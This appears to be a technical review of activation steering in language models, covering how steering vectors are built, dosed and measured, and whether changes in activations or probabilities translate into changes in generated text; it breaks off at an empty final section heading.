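# Measuring whether steering a language model changed its behaviour or only its internal representations

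## Steering a language model, and what counts as a change in its behaviour

Activation steering is a family of methods for changing what a language model does by editing the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its trained weights. Researchers have used steering to make models more truthful, less inclined to flatter the user's opinions, or more willing to accept correction. Because steering requires access to a model's internals, most experiments use open models of about 2 to 15 billion parameters, and their results may not hold for larger ones.

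Whether a steering method works can depend on how one measures it. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* that a published refusal vector made open chat models favour the refusing option in multiple-choice questions without making them refuse more in free text. The multiple-choice result is based on the probabilities of two answer letters, while the free-text result is based on whole replies, which take much more computation to produce.

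### From activations to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the architecture behind most current chat models, starts by looking up a list of numbers for each token. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steers four open models, among them Llama 2 7B Chat, which uses 4,096 numbers per token and 32 layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network (the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each token's list separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Both add to it:

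h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Here h(ℓ) is the list after layer ℓ. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expands this recursion to show that the list after any layer equals the token's original numbers plus everything the layers so far have added. This running sum is the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is called an activation or hidden state.

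After the last layer the model rescales the activation and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so two candidates with logits 2 and 1 get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole step in one line, where W is the unembedding matrix, LN the rescaling and L the last layer:

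p(next token) = softmax(W · LN(h(L)))

The model then usually samples a token from these probabilities, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Greedy decoding instead takes the most probable token every time. The new token joins the input and the computation runs again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of its next-token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and all the earlier tokens in the reply. A different token early in the reply changes the context for every token after it.

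### Adding, selecting and removing directions

The simplest edit adds a fixed steering vector v to an activation h:

h′ = h + αv

The coefficient α sets how strongly the vector is added, and a negative α reverses its direction. Every later layer takes the altered stream as its input. Since the stream is a sum, the vector itself is also carried towards the output. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a test of how much the effect depends on the vector remaining in the stream. The test added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place whatever the layers in between had computed from it. In all fourteen cases, across a Qwen and a Llama model, this removed the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late in the network (around blocks 22–24 in Qwen and 18–25 in Llama). In these models, at least, steering did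 not quickly produce a change that could last without the vector.

The vector usually comes from a contrast. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes taking the difference between a model's activations on two prompts, for example one about love and one about hate. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced, averages such differences over many pairs. To build a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to let people change the model, one proceeds as follows:

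1. Take a question with two answers. One question in their data asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang: (A) yes, (B) no.
2. Make two copies of the prompt. End one with the letter of the corrigible answer, A, and the other with B.
3. Run the model on both copies and record the activation at a chosen layer, at the position of the answer letter. Call these h⁺ and h⁻.
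4. Subtract h⁻ from h⁺. The rest of the prompt is the same in both copies, so the difference holds only what the letter changed.
5. Repeat this for N questions and take the average: v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻).

The averaging matters because a single pair mixes two contrasts, consenting versus declining and "A" versus "B". Suppose each activation had only two numbers. A question whose corrigible answer is A might give the difference (1, 0.5), and one whose corrigible answer is B might give (1, −0.5). Their mean is (1, 0), so the letter contrast cancels and the consent contrast remains. With real data, how well the letter contrast cancels depends on how evenly the corrigible answers are split between A and B.

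Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token position after the user's prompt while the model writes. Im and Li (2025) give theoretical support for using the mean difference. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, they prove that adding it to the negative activations brings them closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. This result is about activations and does not show how the model's text changes.

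A coefficient of 1 can change activations slightly in one model and greatly in another, because the size of residual stream activations varies with layer and architecture. Raj therefore also reports the dose as a relative norm, the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of an activation at that layer. Adding a vector of length 5 to activations of length 50 gives a relative norm of 0.1. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which the effect of steering was highly sensitive to strength, and in which one fixed coefficient often did poorly across varied inputs.

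Inference-time intervention (ITI) steers individual attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained one probe per head in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from activations whether a property is present, here whether an answer is true. They ranked the heads by probe accuracy on held-out examples (the best head reached 83.3%), selected the top K, and shifted the output of each by α standard deviations along a "truthful" direction at every token. The direction can be the probe's weights or the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers. They were motivated by a result from the unsteered model on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, where probe accuracy was 40 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the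 model's answers.

Other researchers take their directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to reconstruct activations by combining a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called an SAE feature, and researchers steer the model by adding one to the residual stream. Choosing the right feature is difficult. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two selection rules. The first picks a feature associated with the concept, and the second picks the feature whose activity best separates examples with the concept from examples without it.

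Direction removal deletes something instead of adding it. For a direction u of length 1, the edit is

h′ = h − (u·h)u

where u·h, the dot product, measures how far h extends along u. If h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Nothing along u survives, so any reading along u afterwards is zero by construction. To remove several perpendicular directions at once, one subtracts UUᵀh, where the columns of U are the directions. (Gao and colleagues apply the same projection to a steering vector, to split it into a part that drives the choice of answer letter and a remainder.) A zero along u does not show that the concept has gone. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction which steers refusal need not be the only form in which the model represents refusal.

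All these methods rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Barez and colleagues define the hypothesis as two claims. The first is that the projection of an activation onto the direction roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and the second is that adding the direction influences behaviour accordingly. Evidence for the first claim is much easier to collect than evidence for the second.

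### Three levels of change

"The vector changed the model" can mean three things, and each has an exact definition.

Steering changes the activations if, on the same input, h′ differs from h at some layer and token position. This is trivially true at the edited layer, where the difference is αv, so even a random vector meets the condition. The comparison is informative only at later layers, or when it tests whether a particular property has changed.

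Steering changes the output probabilities if the steered and unsteered models give different probabilities to some next token or candidate answer after the same preceding tokens. The experimenter supplies those preceding tokens, so the model never continues from text it generated under steering.

Steering changes a model's behaviour if, over a set of prompts and with a stated decoding rule, the steered model's own outputs show the property at a different rate or to a different degree than the unsteered model's. These outputs include text and, for models that use tools, actions. A difference between two single runs is not enough, because sampling alone can produce one. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes steering three models of roughly 20 to 31 billion parameters with the mean difference between corrupted and correct tool results, and counting how often the agents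 adopted the tool's results on 100 held-out coding problems. Adoption generally fell, but accuracy improved little. At the highest steering strength, all three models lost accuracy even when the tool was right.

If the decoding rule is fixed, steering can change the generated text only by changing the token probabilities, and it can change those only by changing the last layer's activations. But activations can change without affecting the probabilities, and probabilities can change without affecting the text. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards short-term rewards and asked whether it wanted a car now or a better one in a year. The model still chose to wait. Yet at the word that decided the answer, "immediate" had risen from outside the ten most likely tokens to a probability of 0.39,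 level with "latter", the word the model produced, so another random sample could have given the opposite answer.

Each of the usual measurements observes one of these levels:

| Measurement | What goes into it | Level it observes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation similarity | Activations or steering vectors | Activations |
| Probe reading | Activations, through a trained classifier | Activations |
| Likelihood margin | Log-probabilities of a target answer and its alternative | Output probabilities |
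| Multiple-choice score | Probabilities of the listed answers | Output probabilities |
| Text-embedding similarity | Finished texts, which an encoder model turns into vectors | Generated text |
| Judge rating | Finished texts, which another language model scores by a rubric | Generated text |

Embedding similarities and likelihoods are easy to misclassify. The word "embedding" is ambiguous, and Im and Li use it for the steered model's own hidden states, so similarity between those embeddings is a measure of activations. Likelihoods can look like free-text evidence when the candidate answers are full sentences. Pres and colleagues, for example, score open-ended continuations to chat-style prompts, but GPT-4 wrote the continuations, and the steered model only assigns them probabilities.

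### Cosine similarity, AUROC and KL divergence

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same direction). For (1, 0) and (1, 1) it is 0.71. It ignores length, so a steering vector and the same vector multiplied by ten have a cosine similarity of 1, even if they affect the text differently.

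AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two true statements get probe scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones get 0.5 and 0.1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. Yang and colleagues use AUROC to pick SAE features.

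Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln(P(y)/Q(y))

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q agree, and swapping them generally changes the result. If a model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 before steering (Q) and 0.5 each after it (P), the divergence is 0.51. Li and colleagues computed it on ordinary web text to measure how far ITI moved LLaMA from its usual predictions. The average divergence on text unrelated to the target behaviour is the off-target KL, which expresses the steering dose as the amount it disturbs the model. KL doesn't show the direction of a change, so steering towards truthfulness and steering towards gibberish can produce the same value.

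### Why researchers use cheap measurements

Computing the probability of an answer letter takes one pass through the model. Generating a 100-token reply takes about 100 passes, and the reply then has to be rated. Li and colleagues call human annotation expensive and rely mainly on two fine-tuned GPT-3 models, which classify each answer as true or false and as informative or not.

A steering vector doesn't come with its settings, so researchers have to find them by testing. Panickssery and colleagues can produce a CAA vector in under five minutes on a single GPU, but to find out where to add it, they tried every layer with multipliers of −1 and 1 and scored 50 held-out multiple-choice questions per behaviour. They used GPT-4 ratings of free text as a further check. Raj's search was much larger. After a scan of all layers, it tested nine layers at nine doses for seven behaviours in four models.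 With 1,233 validation questions across the behaviours, this meant scoring about 400,000 questions. Using 100-token replies instead would have required about 40 million generated tokens and 400,000 ratings.

Researchers use larger samples for tests that take fewer resources to run. Gao and colleagues presented each of 1,536 test pairs in 108 ways, about 166,000 combinations per model, but used only 918 generated responses for their free-text comparison. Yang and colleagues ran the benchmarks that needed fewer resources on 500 concepts and the others on 50.

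Multiple-choice tests are inexpensive, and they also avoid the need to judge whether a paragraph is corrigible, which is partly a matter of opinion, by measuring the probability the model gives to each answer letter. Pres and colleagues grant that this makes a model's inclination easy to measure, but they criticise researchers' reliance on it for assuming that success will carry over to open-ended use. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2026), a study of steering in summarisation, also describes earlier work as mostly confined to multiple-choice and toy tasks.

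The tuning also affects how to interpret later results. If a researcher chooses the layer and dose by answer-letter probabilities, those settings have not been optimised for free text. If the vector then has little effect on free text, the settings may be the reason, and the researcher would need to run a search scored on generated text to find out.

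## Why activations can move while behaviour stays the same

A model's output is much more sensitive to changes along some directions in activation space than along others. A steering vector that points mostly along the less sensitive directions can change the activation a lot while barely changing the answer.

### The first-order effect of a push

Let s be a behaviour score that depends on the activation h, such as the log-probability of a truthful answer minus that of a false one. The gradient ∇s lists the rates at which s changes as each number in h increases. Adding a vector v with a small coefficient c changes the score by about

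Δs ≈ c(v·∇s)

Only the part of v that lies along the gradient contributes to this dot product, so the perpendicular part has no first-order effect, however long it is.

Most of a steering vector is usually perpendicular to the gradient of the behaviour score. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 (1/√4,096) with any given gradient. Real steering vectors align better, but perhaps less than one would expect. In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured the gradient of an anti-flattery score in Qwen3-14B and found that its cosine with their CAA vector was 0.15. The square of 0.15 is about 0.02, so roughly 98% of the vector's squared length had no first-order effect on the score.

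A toy model with three numbers per activation shows how this affects the usual measurements. Let the activation be h = (3, 4, 0), and let the margin between two answers be 4(x − 3.5), where x is the activation's first coordinate. The gradient of the margin is (4, 0, 0), and softmax turns the margin into a probability.

| Vector added | Relative norm | Cosine with original h | Margin | Answer probability |
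|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| (0, 0, 5) | 1.0 | 0.71 | −2 | 0.12 |
| (0.4, 0, 0) | 0.08 | 0.998 | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.99 | 2 | 0.88 |

Adding (0, 0, 5) rotates the activation by 45 degrees without changing the answer, whereas adding (1, 0, 0), a vector one fifth as long, barely rotates the activation but reverses the answer. Ranking these interventions by how far they move the activation would therefore reverse their order by effect on the answer.

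The push of 0.4 more than triples the answer's probability, but greedy decoding still picks the other answer, because 0.40 is below one half.

### Why equal lengths are not equal doses

If a steering vector's length is a poor guide to its effect, it is also a poor way to set steering strength when comparing two vectors. Luo and colleagues use off-target KL divergence instead, and their argument requires one more approximation.

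The KL divergence between the unsteered and steered token probabilities is zero at c = 0 and can never be negative, so its slope there is zero. The leading term is therefore quadratic:

κ ≈ ½c² vᵀFv

Here κ is the off-target KL and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the token probabilities are to each direction in activation space. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that when the push comes just before the unembedding matrix, vᵀFv equals the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. If a vector raises every logit by the same amount, the variance is zero, and softmax gives the same probabilities as before. In the toy model, vᵀFv is 16 × 0.12 × 0.88, or about 1.7, for a push of length 1 along x, and 0 for a push of length 1 along the third coordinate.

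*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) argues that distances between representations that feed a softmax should be measured by this kind of sensitivity. Most steering happens many layers earlier. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to intermediate layers by replacing F with JᵀHJ, where H is the Fisher matrix at the final layer and J (the Jacobian) contains the rates at which the final activation changes with the earlier one.

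The resulting matrix shows that sensitivity varies enormously between directions. In GPT-2 Small, which is small enough for an exact calculation, the value for the most sensitive direction was tens of millions of times that for the least sensitive. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the median effective number of sensitive directions was only about 3 to 6 out of 4,096, depending on the layer. The figures for these two models come from an approximation that keeps only the 50 leading directions. Two vectors of equal norm can therefore differ by orders of magnitude in how much they disturb the output.

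The same mismatch appears at steering strengths far too large for the formula to apply. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, Entesari and colleagues found that vectors from one optimisation method were 5.5 times as long as those from plain reward optimisation but produced only 1.9 times the KL divergence. If KL depended only on squared length, the KL ratio would have been about 30.

Solving the formula for c and substituting the result into Δs gives the equation behind Luo and colleagues' choice of dose:

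Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

Suppose a researcher compares a CAA vector with a random vector of the same length, and the random one has less effect on behaviour. The random vector may be poorly aligned with the behaviour, or it may hardly disturb the output. Holding κ equal rules out the second explanation, so the comparison depends on how much of each vector's disturbance affects the behaviour. Luo and colleagues chose each vector's coefficient so that κ fell between 0.09 and 0.11 on neutral prompts, without looking at behaviour scores.

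This seems clearly fairer than matching norms, though it isn't a universal unit of dose. The value of κ depends on the neutral prompts, the number of tokens and the model. A vector that has little effect on encyclopaedia text might have a large effect on medical questions.

Steering vectors can also be compared by how much they disturb the model to produce the same effect. Wang and colleagues steered models towards inflected verbs, such as "runs" instead of "run", until the inflected forms reached a set probability. At early and middle layers, CAA changed the probabilities of unrelated tokens more than Wang and colleagues' sensitivity-corrected direction did, with a median KL ratio of 2.2 in Llama-3-8B and 1.8 in Qwen3-8B.

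### Where the small-push approximation breaks

The toy model's margin is linear in x, so the first-order formula gives it exactly. The formula is less accurate for the probability, which rises by 0.42 per unit of x at the starting point. At that rate, a push of 1 would raise the probability from 0.12 to 0.54, but it actually reaches 0.88. The KL formula also becomes less accurate as the push grows. It gives 0.0084 for a push of 0.1, where the true value is 0.0093, and 0.84 for a push of 1, where the true value is 1.52.

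In a real model the later layers are nonlinear too, and the gradient changes from one input to the next. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on maths problems to train a separate steering vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, then tracked how each vector changed later activations. If the later layers acted as one fixed linear map, a given vector would shift every token's activation in the same direction. This was nearly true one layer later, where the average cosine between individual shifts and their mean was at least 0.8. The agreement weakened in subsequent layers, although the cosine stayed above 0.3 and rose again towards the end of the network.

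Wang and colleagues derive a radius within which the quadratic KL formula is guaranteed to be accurate to a chosen tolerance. This guarantee is very cautious. In their small synthetic models, their steps were typically 239 times longer than the radius, yet the computed steering direction had a median cosine of at least 0.997 with the exact solution. The local geometry may therefore be more reliable for choosing a steering direction than for predicting the size of the resulting change.

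Luo and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Off-target KL did grow with the square of the coefficient, but the effect per unit of √κ varied, whereas their equation for Δs requires it to be constant. Random vectors also raised the behaviour score on average. First-order theory can't explain this, because it implies that a random vector is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, so the effects should cancel.

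A steering vector with a modest KL over a few tokens can change a long answer substantially, because the KL for a whole reply is the sum of the expected KLs at each position. Each expectation is over the text the steered model has written so far, which single-token formulas don't cover. If each token contributes 0.01, a 500-token reply reaches 5, and a typical steered reply is then about 150 times (e⁵) more probable under the steered model than under the original one. Entesari and colleagues prove that their approximation also handles the influence of early tokens on later ones for small vectors and a fixed reply length, but they give no such guarantee for large interventions.

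### Different vectors with the same effect

The perpendicular part of a vector has no first-order effect, so it can vary freely. In the toy model, (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) are orthogonal, and each raises the answer's probability to 0.88. The vectors (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −5) also raise it to 0.88, though they point in nearly opposite directions (cosine −0.92).

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extend this from one score to all the logits. To first order, steering changes the logits by cJv, where J now contains the rates at which the logits respond to the activation. If a nonzero vector v₀ is in the null space of J, meaning that Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, and adding any multiple of v₀ to v gives a different steering vector with the same outputs. The steering vector is then non-identifiable, meaning that nobody can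 tell from the outputs which of these vectors produced them.

The proof holds only for the linear approximation, and it assumes that the null space of J contains a nonzero vector. This isn't guaranteed, since a vocabulary has many more tokens than an activation has dimensions. The same v₀ would also have to lie in the null space for every prompt, although J varies between prompts. The lopsided matrices in *FishBack* make a weaker claim plausible, that many directions have almost no effect on the output.

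Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on five traits, including formality and truthfulness. For each trait they made one vector from the mean difference and another from the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. Classifiers scored the text generated with each vector, and the scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. Adding random orthogonal vectors to the original vector changed the scores by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average.

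These results are weaker evidence than they look. Two vectors that both steered poorly would also get similar scores. More seriously, the random additions were not in the null space. A null-space vector would leave the logits unchanged, but in Qwen the additions moved them 85% to 105% as far as the original steering had. Venkatesh and Kurapath note that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the logits even further. But this also removes the original vector's effect, so one would expect a larger shift whether or not there is a null space. In another test, across different kinds of prompt, the differences reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisy classifiers. The experiments do support a looser kind of equivalence, where a classifier gives similar scores to text from models whose token probabilities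 differ.

Sinii and colleagues provide better evidence from steering vectors trained at different layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The change that an early layer's vector caused at a later layer was nearly orthogonal to the vector trained at that later layer. Yet vectors at most layers raised the model's mean accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 14% to between 35% and 40%. The vectors from every layer except the last also produced similar average shifts at the final layer, with cosines of at least 0.75 between them. Sinii and colleagues also cite a report of more than 800 orthogonal vectors that made a model write code.

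To first order, many mutually orthogonal vectors can have the same effect on behaviour, but they must be longer than a vector along the gradient. Their squared cosines with the gradient can't add up to more than 1. If 800 such vectors have equal cosines, each cosine is at most 0.035, so each vector must be at least about 28 times as long as one along the gradient to match its effect.

Training doesn't always find an orthogonal substitute. When Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15, constrained to be orthogonal to the originals, neither matched the original's performance. The toy model suggests one possible reason. The vector (1, 0, 1) has an orthogonal substitute because part of its length lies in a direction that doesn't affect the answer, whereas no vector orthogonal to (1, 0, 0) moves the answer at all. Vectors trained directly for accuracy may have less of their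 length in directions that don't affect the answer, though it is also possible that a substitute exists and the training failed to find it.

### From geometry to predictions about behaviour

The size of a change in activations therefore doesn't show whether behaviour changed. Nor does comparing a new vector with one that works show whether the new one will work, since it may succeed even if the two are orthogonal and fail even if they are similar. In the toy model, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both have a cosine of 0.71 with the working vector (1, 0, 1), but only (1, 0, 0) moves the answer. Successful steering also doesn't show that the vector is *the* direction in which the model represents the concept, since other vectors might have had the same effect.

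Geometry can still suggest predictions worth testing. For small doses, reversing a vector should reverse its effect. At equal off-target KL, a vector that puts more of its disturbance along the behaviour gradient should have a larger effect. These predictions are probably more reliable for averages over prompts than for single prompts. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the parts of a vector that point away from the ideal direction can help or hinder a concept, depending on the input. In the paper's model, one can estimate the size of those parts in advance, but not whether they will help or hinder.

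Wang and colleagues tested their theory's prediction that correcting for sensitivity should help most when the concept's gradient is spread over many directions of unequal sensitivity. At the deepest layers they tested, the rank correlation between this spread and the benefit of correcting was 0.50 in Llama-3-8B and 0.62 in Qwen3-8B, but at the early layers it was near zero. They measured the benefit as a smaller change in token probabilities, so even where the prediction held, the results don't show what the models would have written.

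## Whether similarity between activations predicts the effect of steering

Researchers use similarity between activations to forecast whether a steering vector will work. Some also use it after steering, citing a shift in the activations as evidence that the vector worked. Nearly all the favourable results concern forecasting.

A shift in activations measured after steering is poor evidence that behaviour changed, because steering directly adds that shift. A contrastive activation addition (CAA) vector is the mean of the positive training activations minus the mean of the negative ones, so adding it with a coefficient of 1 moves the negative mean exactly onto the positive mean, whether or not the model's answers change.

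### Agreement and separation among training examples

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways to predict the effect of steering using only the activations already collected to build a CAA vector.

The first is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the differences that were averaged to produce it. Suppose two training pairs give the differences (3, 4) and (3, −4). The steering vector is their mean, (3, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with each of them. Its length is 3, while each difference has length 5, because their second components cancel.

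The other forecast uses separation, meaning how far apart the positive and negative activations lie along the steering vector. Braun and colleagues project every training activation onto the line through the two means and compute the discriminability index:

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

Here m⁺ and m⁻ are the mean positions of the two groups on the line, and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances. If the means are 2 apart, d′ is 4 when each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 1 when each has a standard deviation of 2. For normally distributed activations, these values correspond to AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.76. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer master's thesis on the same experiments, Braun (2025) prefers d′ to AUROC because d′ keeps rising as groups that no longer overlap move further apart.

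### Predicting which behaviours respond

Braun and colleagues built CAA vectors for 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. They used one layer of Llama 2 7B Chat, with 250 training pairs and 500 test questions per dataset. They subtracted the logit of the alternative answer from the logit of the target answer and compared this difference with and without steering, but did not have the model write replies.

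Both measures predicted the effect of steering on a dataset as a whole. In datasets where the training differences were more similar, or the two groups were more clearly separated, steering had a larger average effect and shifted the answers to fewer questions in the wrong direction. The rank correlations were statistically significant.

However, steering can have a positive average effect and still fail on many questions. Braun and colleagues tried seven formats for the training prompts, and every format raised the target answer's logit on average. But steering lowered it relative to the alternative on 29–43% of the test questions, depending on the format. In individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. In the six most steerable datasets, the average effect was 2.12 to 3.15 logits, which multiplies the odds of the target answer by about 8 to 23, but steering still had the opposite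 effect on 9.5–22.5% of questions. In the six least steerable, it had the opposite effect on about half, and the average effect was negative with some formats.

Steering can move the logit difference the wrong way without changing the answer. If the difference falls from 5 to 4, the probability of the target answer only drops from 0.993 to 0.982. But a researcher who wants to know whether steering will help with a particular question can't rely on the average effect.

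Part of the correlation between agreement and effect size may come from differences in steering strength. Braun reports that a typical training difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable. Since the main experiments used a coefficient of 1 throughout, the behaviours with the least agreement were also steered most weakly. Steering strength is a weaker explanation for why some questions shifted in the wrong direction, because halving the steering vector halves its effect, to first order, without changing the sign. The link between agreement and the share of questions that shifted in the wrong direction is therefore probably the stronger result.

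Similarity between steering vectors is also a limited guide to their effects. Vectors built from the same questions in different prompt formats had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no format steered consistently better than the others. Datasets that responded well to one format's vectors usually responded well to the others' too, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of formats. For individual questions, the correlations varied much more, and some were negative.

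Adding an instruction or worked examples to the training prompts increased directional agreement but didn't improve steering. One likely reason is that the same added text precedes every training pair, so it contributes a similar difference each time, whether or not that difference matters for the behaviour. Braun notes that the test prompts may also have favoured vectors from the original format. Agreement therefore seems useful for comparing behaviours under one prompt format, but not for choosing between formats.

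Separation also depends on the direction along which one measures it. Braun trained linear classifiers on the same activations and found directions that separated the two groups with little or no overlap, even in the less steerable datasets. This is unsurprising, because each classifier was trained on 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions each, and a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups with that few points in that many dimensions. The distance between the groups along these directions still varied with steerability.

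### Predicting which layer or feature to use

In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether d′ can replace a search over layers when choosing where to steer. They steered Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B towards five behaviours. Trying 22 layers with five coefficients each took 110 runs per behaviour, whereas steering only at the layer with the highest d′ took five.

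In multiple-choice tests, where the outcome was the model's chosen answer, steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83% of the gain from steering at the best layer. Using validation questions to pick the best of the three highest-d′ layers achieved 97%.

Hundia and colleagues then repeated the experiment with free text, which GPT-4o-mini rated for the target behaviour. They excluded settings that produced too many garbled replies. Here the result depended on how they built the vector:

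| Activations used to build the vector | Gain recovered by top layer | Gain recovered by best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

This is the best evidence here that geometry can help with steering free text. However, it only concerns choosing a layer for a given behaviour, and the best-of-three method still requires a behavioural test to choose among the three layers. Hundia and colleagues don't compare d′ with a fixed middle layer or three random ones. Such a simple rule might do fairly well, since Raj found that the best layers for seven behaviours all fell between 11 and 16 in three 32-layer models.

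Some large misses also don't show up in the medians. In the version that used the last token before the response, the layer with the highest d′ gave Llama a hallucination score of 0.44, while the best layer gave 0.97.

*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar question about SAE features. For each feature, they found the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate in generated text by 10 percentage points over 100 prompts. They compared this coefficient with how crowded the feature's direction was, measured by its average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours in the SAE.

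Features in crowded regions generally needed smaller coefficients. The rank correlation between crowding and coefficient size (ρ, which runs from −1 to 1) was −0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, but only −0.288 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-8B, it was near zero among features that reached the threshold. When Khan and colleagues included features that didn't, it rose to +0.275, so crowded features tended to be harder to steer. They describe the Qwen result as a boundary condition of the method, but it could equally count as a failed replication.

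Some features may be easier to steer because their neighbours also promote refusal, rather than because of crowding itself. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with an average refusal direction as the neighbours of features that were hard to steer. Pushing along one feature also pushes along its neighbours, which helps if they promote refusal too. Crowding by directions unrelated to refusal would not help in this way.

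The forecast also depends partly on intervention. Khan and colleagues compute crowding from the SAE's weights alone, but they first limited the candidates to features that were more active on relevant prompts and that changed the model's output probabilities in a trial intervention. Among these features, crowding helped to rank them but explained almost none of the variation in the required coefficient.

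Khan and colleagues scored free-text responses by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". Compared with an independent judge, this method found only 57.5% of refusals. Agreement with the judge fell to 60% at a coefficient of 10 and 50% at 20, so the errors depended on the dose, which is the quantity they were trying to predict. They argue that the missed refusals make the true relationship look weaker than it is, but that would be a reasonable conclusion only if the errors were random.

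### Near-perfect correlations without generated text

*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) reports the strongest correlations. It compares up to 69 sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into one vector and don't write text. For each model, Raju measured how well the distances between sentence vectors matched the sentences' labels. The match is good when sentences with the same label lie close together and sentences with different labels lie far apart.

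Raju then trained a probe on separate sentences, moved the sentence vectors along the probe's weight direction, and recorded the largest drop in the probe's accuracy. Models with better-organised distances had larger drops, with rank correlations of 0.89 for synthetic sentences about sentiment, 0.96 for film reviews and 0.97 for a task about whether one sentence implies another.

The outcome here is a probe's accuracy on the vectors that Raju moved, not a logit, a choice or free text, so the correlation links two measurements of the same embeddings. Part of the correlation is also built in, because models whose classes are easier to tell apart have more accuracy to lose. On a balanced two-class task, a large enough push makes the probe put every sentence in one class, and its accuracy falls to 50%. A probe that starts at 95% can therefore lose 45 points, while one that starts at 60% can lose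 only 10.

Raju partly addresses this by controlling for two standard measures of class separation, which leaves correlations of 0.62 to 0.76. The controls don't include the probe's starting accuracy. One of the two measures, the Fisher discriminant, predicted the drop nearly as well by itself, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.95.

A version of Raju's measure that doesn't use labels did much worse on realistic tasks. Its correlation with the drop was 0.77 on the synthetic sentences but only 0.10 on the film reviews and 0.35 on the implication task. This suggests that the internal geometry had to match the distinction the probe was reading, as well as be consistent.

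### Predicting the effect on another behaviour

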